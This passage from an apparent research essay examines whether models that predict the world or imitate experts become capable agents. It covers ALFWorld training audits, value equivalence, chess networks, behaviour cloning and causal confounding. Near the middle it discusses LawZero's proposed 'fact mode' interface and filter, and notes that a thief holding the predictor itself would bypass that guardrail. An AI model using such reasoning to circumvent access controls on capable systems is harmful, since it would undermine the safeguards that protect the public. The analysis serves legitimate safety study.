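In all these experiments, a planner used the model's predictions. A language model can also act directly, by reasoning in text and then naming an action. Several groups have trained such models to predict what they will observe next, and found that they then completed more tasks. The natural explanation is that the models learned how the environment works. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by corrupting the data used to train the models to predict.

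Their main environment was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. In training, it saw a situation and an action, and predicted the next observation. It received a reward of 1 if the prediction was close enough in meaning to a target, and 0 otherwise. The training covered 20,000 examples and did not include playing the game. Che and colleagues compared four versions:

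- One version trained on *true targets*, the observations that really followed.
- Another trained on *mismatched targets*, which were real observations taken from other examples, and therefore usually wrong.
- A third received *random rewards*, decided by a coin flip whatever it predicted.
- The *untrained* model had none of this extra training.

Each version then played each task 64 times. In half of the tests, the prompt listed the actions available at that moment, and in the other half the model had to write a valid command itself.

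| Version | Predictions correct | Success per attempt, with list | Success per attempt, no list | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, with list | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% | 83.9% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% | 83.2% | 70.8% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 74.1% |
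| Untrained | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% | 56.2% | 1.1% |

With the list, training on true targets raised success by 25.8 points and training on coin flips raised it by 18.9, so about three quarters of the gain required no information about the world. The model trained on mismatched targets predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. Without the list, the model trained on true targets was the best predictor but the worst of the three trained agents.

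The records of play suggest that training helped the model waste fewer steps. With the list, 63% of the untrained model's steps were commands that the game did not carry out, and a quarter of its steps were repetitions. In all three trained versions, at most 20% of commands failed and at most about 3% of steps were repetitions. The trained models also weighed alternative actions more often.

Another test used 710 fixed moments in the game. The model trained on true targets favoured the true next observation over a false one by a factor almost ten thousand times larger, on average, than the model trained on mismatched targets did. Yet after reasoning, the two models chose similar actions. The model trained on true targets had learned much more about what would happen next but made little use of it when deciding what to do.

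The same pattern appeared with a different training method, in which the model imitates a teacher that can see the target. Training with true targets gave 29.3% success, and training with mismatched ones gave 26.7%. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, prediction accuracy ranged from 10% to 72% across the trained versions, while success per attempt stayed between 1.1% and 1.7%. These success rates are so low that the differences between them mean little.

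Correct information did help. With the list, the model trained on true targets scored 2.8 points higher than the one with mismatched targets and 6.9 points higher than the one with random rewards. In a further test, Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among a model's answers to the same question. This lowered the true-target model's score by 8.9 points and the mismatched model's by 2.8, even though the mismatched model's predictions became much more accurate.

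### How far the audit generalises

The audit's main weakness is that all its experiments use models from one family, Qwen2.5, which is known to respond strangely to random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random rewards improved a mathematical Qwen2.5 model by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse.

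Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that the training algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that strengthens habits the model already has. Another is that the model had seen the test problems before. It could complete more than half of them when given the first 60% of the text. A third is that stronger models of any family benefit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of OLMo-2 the same answers and the same random rewards to learn from. The results differed, so the effect depends at least partly on the learner.

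*Checking the Checkers* warns that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful. This applies to the audit, because ALFWorld dates from 2021. However, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found only marginal gains in a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, the type of model the audit used. The known effect in mathematics therefore may not explain the ALFWorld result. The comparison between true and mismatched targets is also less exposed to this problem, because both versions started from the same model and neither received random rewards.

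The evidence has other limits. The audit's error bars come from resampling tasks rather than repeating the training, so the ordering of the three trained versions could be partly due to chance. The most accurate version in ALFWorld, one of those that learned from a teacher, was right only 59% of the time, and a version that was right 95% of the time might use its knowledge better. Che and colleagues also tried random rewards on VisualWebArena, where the agent uses websites through screenshots, and the share of 201 tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%. They did not train a version with true targets there, so this result can't show whether correct predictions help.

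The audit is evidence that better prediction does not automatically lead to better action. It did not test whether giving an accurate model to a planner helps, because the agent in these games had no planner that was forced to use the predictions.

It also provides some support for the strong transfer claim. Before any further training, the model solved over half of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts, and training that contained no information about the game nearly tripled its success rate per attempt. Much of the competence must therefore already have been in the model. But the model had already gone through instruction training, so it was not a pure predictor.

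### Models that are accurate where it counts

If average accuracy is the wrong target, one response is to train the model for its use. The theory behind this is *value equivalence*, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. Take a policy π and a value function v, which assigns a number to each state according to how good it is. The *Bellman update* computes how good a state is from the reward now and the average value of the next state:

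(T_π v)(s) = E[ r + γ·v(s′) ],

where the action comes from π. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every combination of them.

If the dam's owner cares only about flooding, a value-equivalent model can be wrong about water temperature and fish numbers. It can even predict a single river level with certainty when two levels are equally likely, as long as the value of that level equals the average value of the two. MuZero, the game-playing program mentioned earlier, plans with a model of this kind, which tracks values and isn't designed to reproduce the board.

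Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, work out when a model leads to optimal decisions. Let V* be the best achievable score from each state. It is sufficient that

E_true[V*(s′) | s, a] − E_model[V*(s′) | s, a] = Δ

for every state s and action a, with the same constant Δ. As noted earlier, an error that is the same for every option does no harm. Training for accuracy does not aim at this condition, and Anand and colleagues prove that the model that fits the data best need not be the one that gives the best decisions.

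Their simplest example is a battery whose owner buys electricity at twice the selling price. Local supply and demand randomly shift the charge by up to 5% of capacity at each step, and letting the charge fall below zero carries a heavy penalty. A model that correctly predicts the average next charge leads to a policy that differs a lot from the best one, because the average leaves out the random shifts, which matter most when the battery is almost empty.

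Anand and colleagues show that a model that predicts the average outcome can be nearly optimal for keeping a smoothly behaving system close to a target. An accurate average forecast may therefore be enough for the dam's engineer to hold the reservoir at a fixed level, but not to earn the most from selling electricity while keeping the water just below the flood limit.

A model's total error can be a poor guide to how well an agent performs with it. In a controlled experiment, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026, *Not All Errors Matter*) built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the 12 variables describing the world matter for this task, and the other half are distractions. They added errors to one half or the other and gave 55 models to the same planner. Success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant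 variables. With two models whose total errors differed by 1%, the planner succeeded in 97% and 37% of attempts.

Some of this follows from the design, since the planner looked only at the relevant variables. It is more informative that small errors in those variables did no harm until they were big enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong square, at which point success collapsed. That fits the flat results in TwoRoom. The ranking of the models also reversed when the task changed so that a colour, previously a distraction, determined which goal was safe. Wang, Fan and Huang knew which variables mattered because they had built the world. They failed when they tried to estimate which variables mattered from a learned model.

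On more realistic tasks, the designer can often guess which quantities matter for success. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) added a training signal for such quantities, such as the position of the object a robot has to move. At least one version of this signal significantly improved planning in each of four manipulation tasks, while signals for other quantities made no difference. The quantity that helped varied by task, and each model had only one training run. *FF-JEPA* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing existing models. The model that predicted worst on every benchmark was second best at planning on one set of robot tasks, and the best planners all had a good representation of the object being moved.

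Plain accuracy has also gone with better control in some recent experiments. *ε-WM* (2026) tested eleven models with the same planner on a simulated task in which a joint fails, and found a rank correlation of 0.75 between multi-step accuracy and reward. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) trained small language models on the Rubik's Cube. Training them to predict the cube's state made their internal representation of it more accurate, and models with more accurate representations gained more from later reinforcement learning. Every part of the cube's state matters for the solution, so little of a model's accuracy can come from predicting irrelevant details.

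### What the mixed record implies

Greater accuracy mostly failed to improve control when it was measured by one-step error averaged over recorded data, or by how a video looks. It mostly helped when the predictions covered several steps, in states the planner reaches, and concerned things the task depends on. This supports the conditional claim and makes it more specific. It also limits how much value equivalence helps defenders of transfer. A value-equivalent model is useful because someone chose in advance which goals it would serve, and fewer models qualify as the range of policies and goals grows, until only a fully accurate one does. Since V* is what the planner has to find, training a value-equivalent model already involves solving part of the control problem.

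It is less clear how far these results apply to very strong predictors. Objective mismatch arises because models must make errors somewhere. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with finite capacity cannot be accurate everywhere. More of a much better predictor's errors should be too small to change a decision, so the mismatch should shrink in common situations.

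Wang, Fan and Huang found that learned models with similar average errors could be systematically wrong about rare events that decided the outcome. If a dam's logs contain only three floods in thirty years, a model can predict floods badly and still have a very low average error.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a stolen predictor would be, because a model with a mediocre score may still be accurate about exactly what a thief needs, and one with a superb score may fail at the decisive moment. The reliable test is to connect the predictor to a planner and count how often the combined system reaches its goals, which requires the developer to build the agent, at least in a sandbox.

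## Does predicting what an expert would do amount to doing it?

In most of these experiments, a model predicted the world and a planner turned the predictions into actions. The dam's engineer could instead train a model on the same logs to predict the operators' next gate setting, then wire its output to the gate motors. This approach is simpler because it needs no river forecast, reward or planner.

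*Behaviour cloning* is training a policy π to predict a demonstrator's next action from the history so far. Training lowers the average of −log π(a | h), the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the action a recorded after history h. This average is lowest when π(a | h) equals the demonstrator's own probability P(a | h), so that the policy takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrator did after that history. In this sense, training a language model to continue human text is behaviour cloning, with the people who wrote the text as the demonstrators.

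Even a perfect clone can perform worse than the person it copies. The dam's operators opened the gates early on 26% of all days, relying on storm warnings that never entered the logs. The clone learns only how often they did this, so it opens the gates on a random 26% of days. The town then floods with probability 11.8%, compared with 8.1% under the operators. In the paper on imitation and world models cited earlier, Yu calls the condition that fails here *behaviour sufficiency*, meaning that the history must contain everything the demonstrator used to choose.

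### When a classifier becomes a player

Fornasiere and colleagues distinguish a goal-directed chess engine from a classifier without goals. An obvious objection is that a classifier that sorts chess moves by quality becomes a chess player if someone plays its top-rated move every turn. Nothing has changed except that people call its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

A defender can reply that the two systems were still trained differently. If a user always played the lowest-rated move, a system trained on the results of its games would learn to give different ratings, while a classifier trained on correct labels would keep rating moves accurately and lose. That difference matters for whether a predictor might work against its users, but much less for competence, because the classifier combined with one line of code that picks the top-rated move will still win games.

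Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built almost exactly this classifier. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict which of 128 bins each estimate fell into. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

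The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Against other programs its rating was 2299, well below the 2713 of the Stockfish version used to train it.

This is good evidence for the earlier claim that a predictor that can give the chance of winning after each move would need almost nothing else to play well. But the network learned to approximate the results of planning that Stockfish had already done. Stockfish had searched ahead for 50 milliseconds on every move it scored, about 8,864 days of computing in total. Ruoss and colleagues consider the method "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the engine that supplies the answers. Most fields have no such engine. The dam's logs record what the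 operators did and what followed, but include no estimate of what each alternative would have achieved.

Training on those estimates also worked better than training on good moves alone. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict only Stockfish's chosen move, which is plain behaviour cloning, it solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network that predicted the value of every move. A further test suggested that the gap came mainly from the amount of training data, since scoring every move yields about thirty times as many examples.

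The network also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. When several moves all lead to a certain win, they fall into the same top bin, so the program may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and eventually draw. Each prediction can be correct even though the game gets no closer to a win. To prevent such draws, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them scored above 99%.

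"Without search" also means only that no search runs outside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, whose network learned by playing against itself, and found that it represents future moves internally and uses them to choose the next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced this up to seven moves ahead, though the distance depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes cases in which learned habits override the look-ahead. Leela is not a pure predictor, but its network is similar in design and strength to the one that learned from Stockfish, which may therefore look ahead too. If so, a network that has to predict good moves accurately enough may learn some planning.

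### Does it help to imagine the outcome first?

Some recent robots use a *world-action model*, which predicts what the cameras will show next along with the action that would go with it. The main alternative, the *vision-language-action model*, predicts an action directly from images and an instruction. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a vision-language-action model usually starts from a network trained on pictures with text, while a world-action model starts from a video generator, which has already learned a good deal about how scenes change.

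Imagining a future and then acting to bring it about sounds like planning. Yu proves that, in the ideal case, it has the same target as behaviour cloning. The argument is short:

1. The model has two parts. One predicts a future y from the history h, and the other infers the action a from the history and that future.
2. With unlimited data and perfect training, both parts match the logs. The first gives P(y | h) and the second gives P(a | h, y).
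3. In use, the model draws a future from the first part and then an action from the second. Its overall probability of taking action a is Σ_y P(y | h) · P(a | h, y).
4. Each term in that sum is P(a, y | h), the probability that the action and the future occur together. Adding up over all futures leaves P(a | h), which is what a behaviour clone learns.
5. If two policies choose alike after every history, they produce the same sequences of events with the same probabilities. No measure of success can then tell them apart.

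In the dam example, a world-action model predicts a flood on 8.1% of days. It opens the gates early with probability 67.5% on those days, because that is how often the operators had done so on days that ended in a flood. On the other 91.9% of days it predicts a dry town and opens the gates with probability 22.3%. Overall, it opens them on 26% of days, the same as the clone. Predicting the outcome first adds nothing, because the model forecasts what happens with the old operators in charge and then does what they did on such days. It never compares two gate settings. A planner that compares them with an exact interventional model can beat the demonstrator, and Yu shows that it closes the entire gap between the demonstrator's result and the best achievable one. Whether logs alone can supply such a model is a separate question.

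Yu's proof assumes that both systems receive the same history and learn from the same data, that their networks can represent the right answer, and that the world-action model samples futures in proportion to their probability. A robot that generates ten futures and keeps the best one breaks the last assumption, so it may behave better or worse than the demonstrator.

Real training also falls far short of the ideal, so learning to predict the future can have practical benefits. During training, the recorded future is a clue to the recorded action, which makes the action easier to predict. Video is also far more plentiful than records of robot movements. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated the benefit of learning to predict video from the benefit of imagining it at the moment of action, using a simulator with more than fifty tasks for a two-armed robot. A version that had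 learned to predict video but skipped the imagining succeeded on 91.8% of attempts, about eight points more than a version without the video training (83.8%). Imagining the future before acting gave no measurable further benefit, as the two versions that did so succeeded on 90.6% and 91.3% of attempts.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, found that this holds only while the robot stays close to its training. They compared a model that predicts the future when it acts with one that does so only in training, keeping the network and data the same:

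| Test | Predicts the future when acting | Predicts only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks and conditions as in training | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layout and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data at all | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, seen only on video without the actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

This doesn't contradict Yu, whose theorem covers only histories like those in the demonstrations. The bottom row is strong evidence for transfer. The robot had no record of the movements needed for these tasks. It had learned from video what doing them looks like, and from other tasks which movements produce which changes. This was enough for it to succeed more than two thirds of the time. However, the new tasks used the same simulator as the old ones, so the robot did not have to generalize far.

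The robot does not need a clear picture of the future. When Zhou and colleagues stopped the video generator after the first of its ten passes, with the future frames still pure noise, the robot already succeeded far more often on one group of tasks than the model that ignored the future. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points. The benefit seems to come from the network's internal preparation for predicting, so it is doubtful that these robots choose actions by inspecting an imagined outcome.

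### Can an imitator beat the people it imitates?

Behaviour cloning can produce a model that performs better than the people it copies, if it learns from many of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers to predict the next move in chess games from Lichess, using only players rated below a set limit. The training data gave the moves as text, without the board or the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

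They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. At the normal temperature, the model plays like a player drawn at random from its training data, and Zhang and colleagues prove that under their assumptions such a model can't beat its best demonstrator. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote. Suppose each player in some position finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six wrong moves, each 10% of the time. Sampling from these moves gives the right one 40% of the time, while choosing the most common move gives it every time.

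The vote removes only mistakes that differ from person to person. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did, probably because their choices varied less. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

Variation in the operators' decisions isn't always error. Their most common choice was to leave the gates shut, so a low-temperature clone, which favors the most common choice, would never open them early. It would leave out the operators' storm-day decisions, which were their most valuable, and the probability of a flood would rise to 13.6%.

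*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. If people write mostly about what they know, the model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers. It may also combine facts when no single person knew all of them. In a test of the majority vote, a language model learned invented facts from 100 simulated experts. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, but the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The paper's tests measure knowledge rather than action, but they make it plausible that a model trained to imitate many specialists could know more than any one of them about what to do next.

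### How luck misleads a predictor of success

Another way to try to raise the limit on performance is to tell the model how each episode ended. In *return-conditioned prediction*, the model learns to predict an action from the history and the total reward that followed. To use the model, someone enters a high reward, and the system takes the action the model predicts. The Decision Transformer made this approach popular in 2021. The approach seems to turn prediction into optimal action without planning.

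The flaw is that good results can come from bad decisions. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, which the people in the data chose equally often. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third never pays exactly 1. Among the episodes that paid 1, two thirds came from the safe action and one third from the gamble. A model that is asked for a reward of 1 copies these proportions and earns

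⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, when it could have had 1 every time. More data does not help, because the model is already predicting perfectly. The problem had gone largely unnoticed because most standard tests involved little or no chance, so that repeating a successful sequence of actions would succeed again.

To fix this, Paster and colleagues grouped episodes by how the agent behaved and conditioned on each group's average reward. This raised the score on the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81 of the maximum. It works because an average over lucky and unlucky episodes measures the quality of the behaviour. But estimating such averages is much of what ordinary reinforcement learning does, so the method is not much simpler than reinforcement learning.

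*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the method. If success is a yes-or-no event and is the actual goal, imitating the actions that preceded it never lowers the success rate, but may barely raise it. For example, if two levers succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and people in the data pulled each equally often, conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the available gain. With graded rewards, requiring a somewhat better result than usual can speed up the improvement. Requiring too much favours volatile actions that are poor on average, because the imitator, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck" behind their best results.

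This guarantee assumes that the demonstrators acted only on information available to the model, but the dam's operators also used information it lacks. Suppose the engineer uses the clone to predict what the operators did on days when the town stayed dry. They opened the gates early on 22.3% of those days, less often than usual, because most of those days were calm to begin with. A policy that copies what they did on those days floods the town with probability 12.1%, slightly worse than the plain clone's 11.8%.

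### Asking a model of facts about experts

A language model has learned the habits of many people, and a prompt can select among those habits. Fornasiere and colleagues note that when the context sets a goal, such a model often behaves like an agent simply because it imitates the humans who wrote its training text, and they are agents. It can do this even when no one has asked it for a fact.

LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to be a model of facts. Bengio and colleagues describe training data that marks each statement as either a direct observation or someone's claim. When asked about a flood, the system should give the probability of a flood, whereas a text model would give the likely next sentence of a report about one. The system doesn't need to output actions, but what experts do is also a fact about the world. A good enough model of facts could estimate how likely an experienced operator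 would be to raise gate two this morning, and anyone who acted on its answers would be using it as a behaviour clone.

In LawZero's March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues propose that the public should be able to query the system only in "fact mode", the form of statement reserved for known information, and should not be able to ask about the behaviour of agents. For example, users could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out such questions, along with others likely to cause significant harm. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that the two restrictions may be enough for a safe public interface.

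The proposal suggests that LawZero sees predictions of experts as a possible source of usable competence. Its protection is limited because it is part of the interface and would not stop a thief who had the predictor itself. It also covers only questions about what an expert would do. Whether White can force a win after a given move follows from the rules of chess, so answering that question doesn't require predicting any person. Yet Ruoss and colleagues' network reached grandmaster level by estimating something very similar. For the dam, the corresponding question is whether the town will flood if someone raises gate two, and a guardrail has to answer questions of that form.

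There are also limits to what a thief could gain by asking the predictor what an expert would do. The answers are only as good as the predictor's evidence about what experts do, and they leave out whatever the experts knew that the predictor doesn't. Asking about an imaginary expert better than any who has lived doesn't remove these limits, because no record exists of what such a person would do. The predictor could answer correctly only by working out which action would succeed, as a planner does.

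## Can a model trained by watching tell what its own actions would cause?

Whether the dam's logs can supply the interventional model that a planner needs depends on why the operators acted as they did.

Consider the rainy season alone, when heavy rain falls upstream on half of all days. As before, the operators learn of it from telephone calls that never enter the logs. They open the gate on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The chances of a flood are:

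| | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| On rainy days | 30% | 60% |
| On dry days | 2% | 4% |
| In the records, over all days | 27.2% | 9.6% |
| If someone sets the gate regardless of the weather | 16% | 32% |

The last two rows average the first two with different weights:

P(flood | a) = Σ_w P(w | a) · P(flood | w, a)

P(flood | do(a)) = Σ_w P(w) · P(flood | w, a),

where a is the gate setting and w the weather. Of the days on which the gate was open, 90% were rainy, so the recorded figure is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%. Setting the gate from outside does not change the weather, so each kind of day counts for half, which gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%.

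A planner that relies on a perfect model of the records again keeps the gate closed, so the town floods on 32% of days, compared with 18.4% under the operators. Even a behaviour clone, which opens the gate on a random half of days, does better, with floods on 24% of days.

More records of the same kind do not help. Song and Cai (2026) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that when a hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome, even the best observational predictor generally still has some error in predicting the effects of an intervention. For the dam, that predictor's estimate is 11.2 percentage points too high for an open gate and 22.4 points too low for a closed one. Song and Cai study software agents that coordinate several components, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. An agent that has seen many payment updates followed by shipments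 may still wrongly predict what happens when the agent itself changes the payment record. This error passes to downstream components, where it may grow, shrink or cancel out.

The planner might discover its mistake by running the gates. With the gate closed in the rainy season, it would soon see floods on 32% of days instead of the predicted 9.6%. That is more than the 27.2% it predicts for an open gate, so a planner that kept learning would try opening the gate and discover that the risk is lower. But in the earlier example, with a storm one day in five, a closed gate floods the town on 13.6% of days. This still looks better than the 21.1% predicted for an open gate, so that planner, like the AIXI agent with a false theory about gate two, would never discover its mistake.

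### When observation is enough

Yu, in the paper on imitation and world models, lists three conditions under which observational and interventional predictions agree, all standard in the study of causation. Here h is the recorded history and Y(a) is the outcome that action a would produce.

- *Consistency*: if the actor took action a, the recorded outcome is Y(a). This fails if "gate open" in the logs means that the operators opened the gate and also sent a crew to stack sandbags, while the planner's command only moves the gate.
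- *No hidden common cause*: among cases with the same history, the actor's choice carries no further information about what each action would produce. The telephone calls violate this condition.
- *Positivity*: after every history that the planner will face, the actors sometimes took each action that the planner will consider.

These conditions imply that P(y | h, a) = P(y | h, do(a)). Without a hidden common cause, Y(a) has the same distribution in the cases where the actor chose a as in all cases with history h. In the cases where the actor chose a, Y(a) is the recorded outcome, by consistency. Positivity guarantees that such cases exist.

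Incomplete records can still meet the conditions. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *WhatIf* that a hidden variable biases the predictions only if it also influenced the actor's choice. Suppose nobody at the dam measures soil moisture, and the operators know nothing about it beyond what the logs contain. The model's forecasts will be less certain than they could be, but the soil is equally likely to be wet whichever way the operators set the gate, so the comparison between the settings is fair. The rain does bias the comparison because the operators knew about it when they set the gate. Its probability is 50% on an average day but 90% on a day when they opened the gate. To repair the logs, the engineer would have to record the calls. Yang and colleagues list other remedies, such as randomising some actions or using a recorded quantity as a stand-in for the missing one.

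Positivity may be the hardest condition to meet, since competent people rarely try bad actions. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on recordings of experts, then gave a planner new goals in the same environments. Each position and each action in the new tasks had appeared in training, but many combinations of the two were rare. In PushT, for instance, when the pusher is far from the block, experts almost always move it closer. Because the action hardly varies in that situation, a model can predict the recordings well while ignoring its action input.

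Nam and colleagues tested for this by feeding the models different actions from the same starting state. The predictions changed less in regions where the experts had behaved uniformly. They note that low sensitivity does not prove that a prediction is wrong. But planning also suffered, and a PushT model that worked from camera images did poorly when it only had to steer around the block.

When simpler models received the exact positions of everything instead of images, planning for free movement stayed as good or improved. Planning for tasks that involve contact between objects still got worse, and prediction errors on those tasks often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand. Recording the full state is therefore not enough if the recordings do not show the kinds of actions the planner will take.

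Nam and colleagues argue that the logs don't need to cover every action in every situation, which would be impossible. If the flow through the gate depends only on the water level and the width of the opening, the logs must cover combinations of those two quantities, but not every combination of them with the month, the wind and the reading at the next dam. This works only if the model has learned which quantities matter. Learning this is easier for a gate than for a robot pushing blocks, where the relevant quantities change when two objects touch.

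### What one trial is worth

Yu proves how much a learner can lose by only watching. Suppose the dam has an old diversion tunnel that nobody has ever opened. Leaving it shut always yields a result worth ½. Opening it yields 1 in one possible environment and 0 in the other. The records are identical in both, so a learner that has only the records must open the tunnel with the same probability p in both. Its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, is

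(1 − p)/2 in the good environment, and p/2 in the bad one.

The larger of the two regrets is at least ¼, and a learner can achieve ¼ only by tossing a fair coin. An imitator never opens the tunnel, because the operators never did, so its worst-case regret is ½. The result of opening the tunnel once identifies the environment, so a learner that has seen it can have zero regret from then on.

The theorem does not account for the harm from the trial, which could cause a flood in the bad environment. It also assumes the learner has only the records and the goal. A strong predictor might have learned enough hydraulics elsewhere to assign one of the two environments a very low probability. The result is best read as a limit on what can be learned from records alone, however many there are and however well the model fits them.

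The proof relies on an action that nobody has tried, but a similar loss can arise when the operators have tried both actions many times. Yu gives a pair of environments with identical records, one with a hidden common cause and one without. The dam's logs also fit two such environments. In the one described above, opening the gate lowers the risk from 32% to 16%. In the other, the operators toss a coin each morning to decide whether to open the gate, and opening it raises the risk from 9.6% to 27.2%. Either effect is possible, since opening the gate makes room in the reservoir but also sends water towards the town.

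Always keeping the gate closed floods the town 16 percentage points more often than necessary in one world, and always opening it floods the town 17.6 points more often than necessary in the other. The best hedge is to open the gate with probability 48%, which reduces the excess to 8.4 points in both worlds.

Again, the engineer can resolve the question by intervening, but a single day would not be enough because floods depend partly on chance. If the engineer set the gate by coin toss on about 70 days and compared the flood rates under the two settings, the comparison would identify the right world about 95% of the time, even without a record of the rain.

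### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Once a sequence model starts to act, it can fail in a new way, by treating the actions it has generated as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *self-delusion* and distinguishes it from the ordinary problem of hidden common causes in data, because it can affect a model whose predictions about the demonstrators are all correct.

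In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that omit what the expert was told. It correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and will always find the prize. When the model takes the expert's place, it picks a box at random. If it picks box 1, it adds "box 1" to its history and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. It would make the same prediction after picking box 2.

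The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, such as where the prize is, and o the observation that follows action a. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The corrected version drops P(a | θ), which represents the evidence an informed actor's choice would have given about θ. The model can still learn about θ from what happens after it acts, but it no longer treats its own choice of action as evidence.

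Ortega and colleagues show the effect over time with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When a model that imitates the expert without this knowledge plays a machine, its estimated odds that the machine is the best one rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 3, so a losing play still doubles them. In one run of twenty rounds, the model played the same inferior machine nineteen times, although it won only five times in the whole run. It settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs shown, but with the corrected update it settled on the right one in all three.

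If the engineer let a sequence model run the gate, the model would open the gate on a random half of days. Each time it did, the probability it assigned to heavy rain would rise from 50% to 90%. It would then do whatever the operators used to do in a storm, so it might evacuate the town even when the sky was clear.

Language models can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the claim with more confidence.

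Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires knowing what causes what. If a magician put the prize into whichever box the player chose, the player's choice would determine where the prize is, and the ordinary update would be right. A model can learn to make the distinction if an expert tells it, in each situation it reaches, what the expert would have done there. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described the problem as open for a model that has only recordings. They expect little harm where the observations are enough to reveal the hidden facts.

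Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on records of its own actions in the environment, which does not require an expert. The model did not know where the prize was when it chose those actions, so its choices carry no information about the prize, and the false inference disappears. They prove that, under simplified conditions, repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit.

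Retraining also corrects a related mistake about who will act later. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. Asked to play like a winner, the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though after a diamond it would choose two more and win. Its first move is cautious because it predicts as if a random player will finish the game. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, and so on.

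A larger model or more of the same data fixes neither problem, because the predictions about the people in the data were already correct. The model lacks experience of its own behaviour.

### Accurate forecasts with misplaced effects

Theory shows that a model can predict well and still be wrong about what its own actions would cause. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) tested for this in trained world models, using simulated systems where each action's effects are known. The simulations included irrelevant variables that moved together with the action in training but not in the test.

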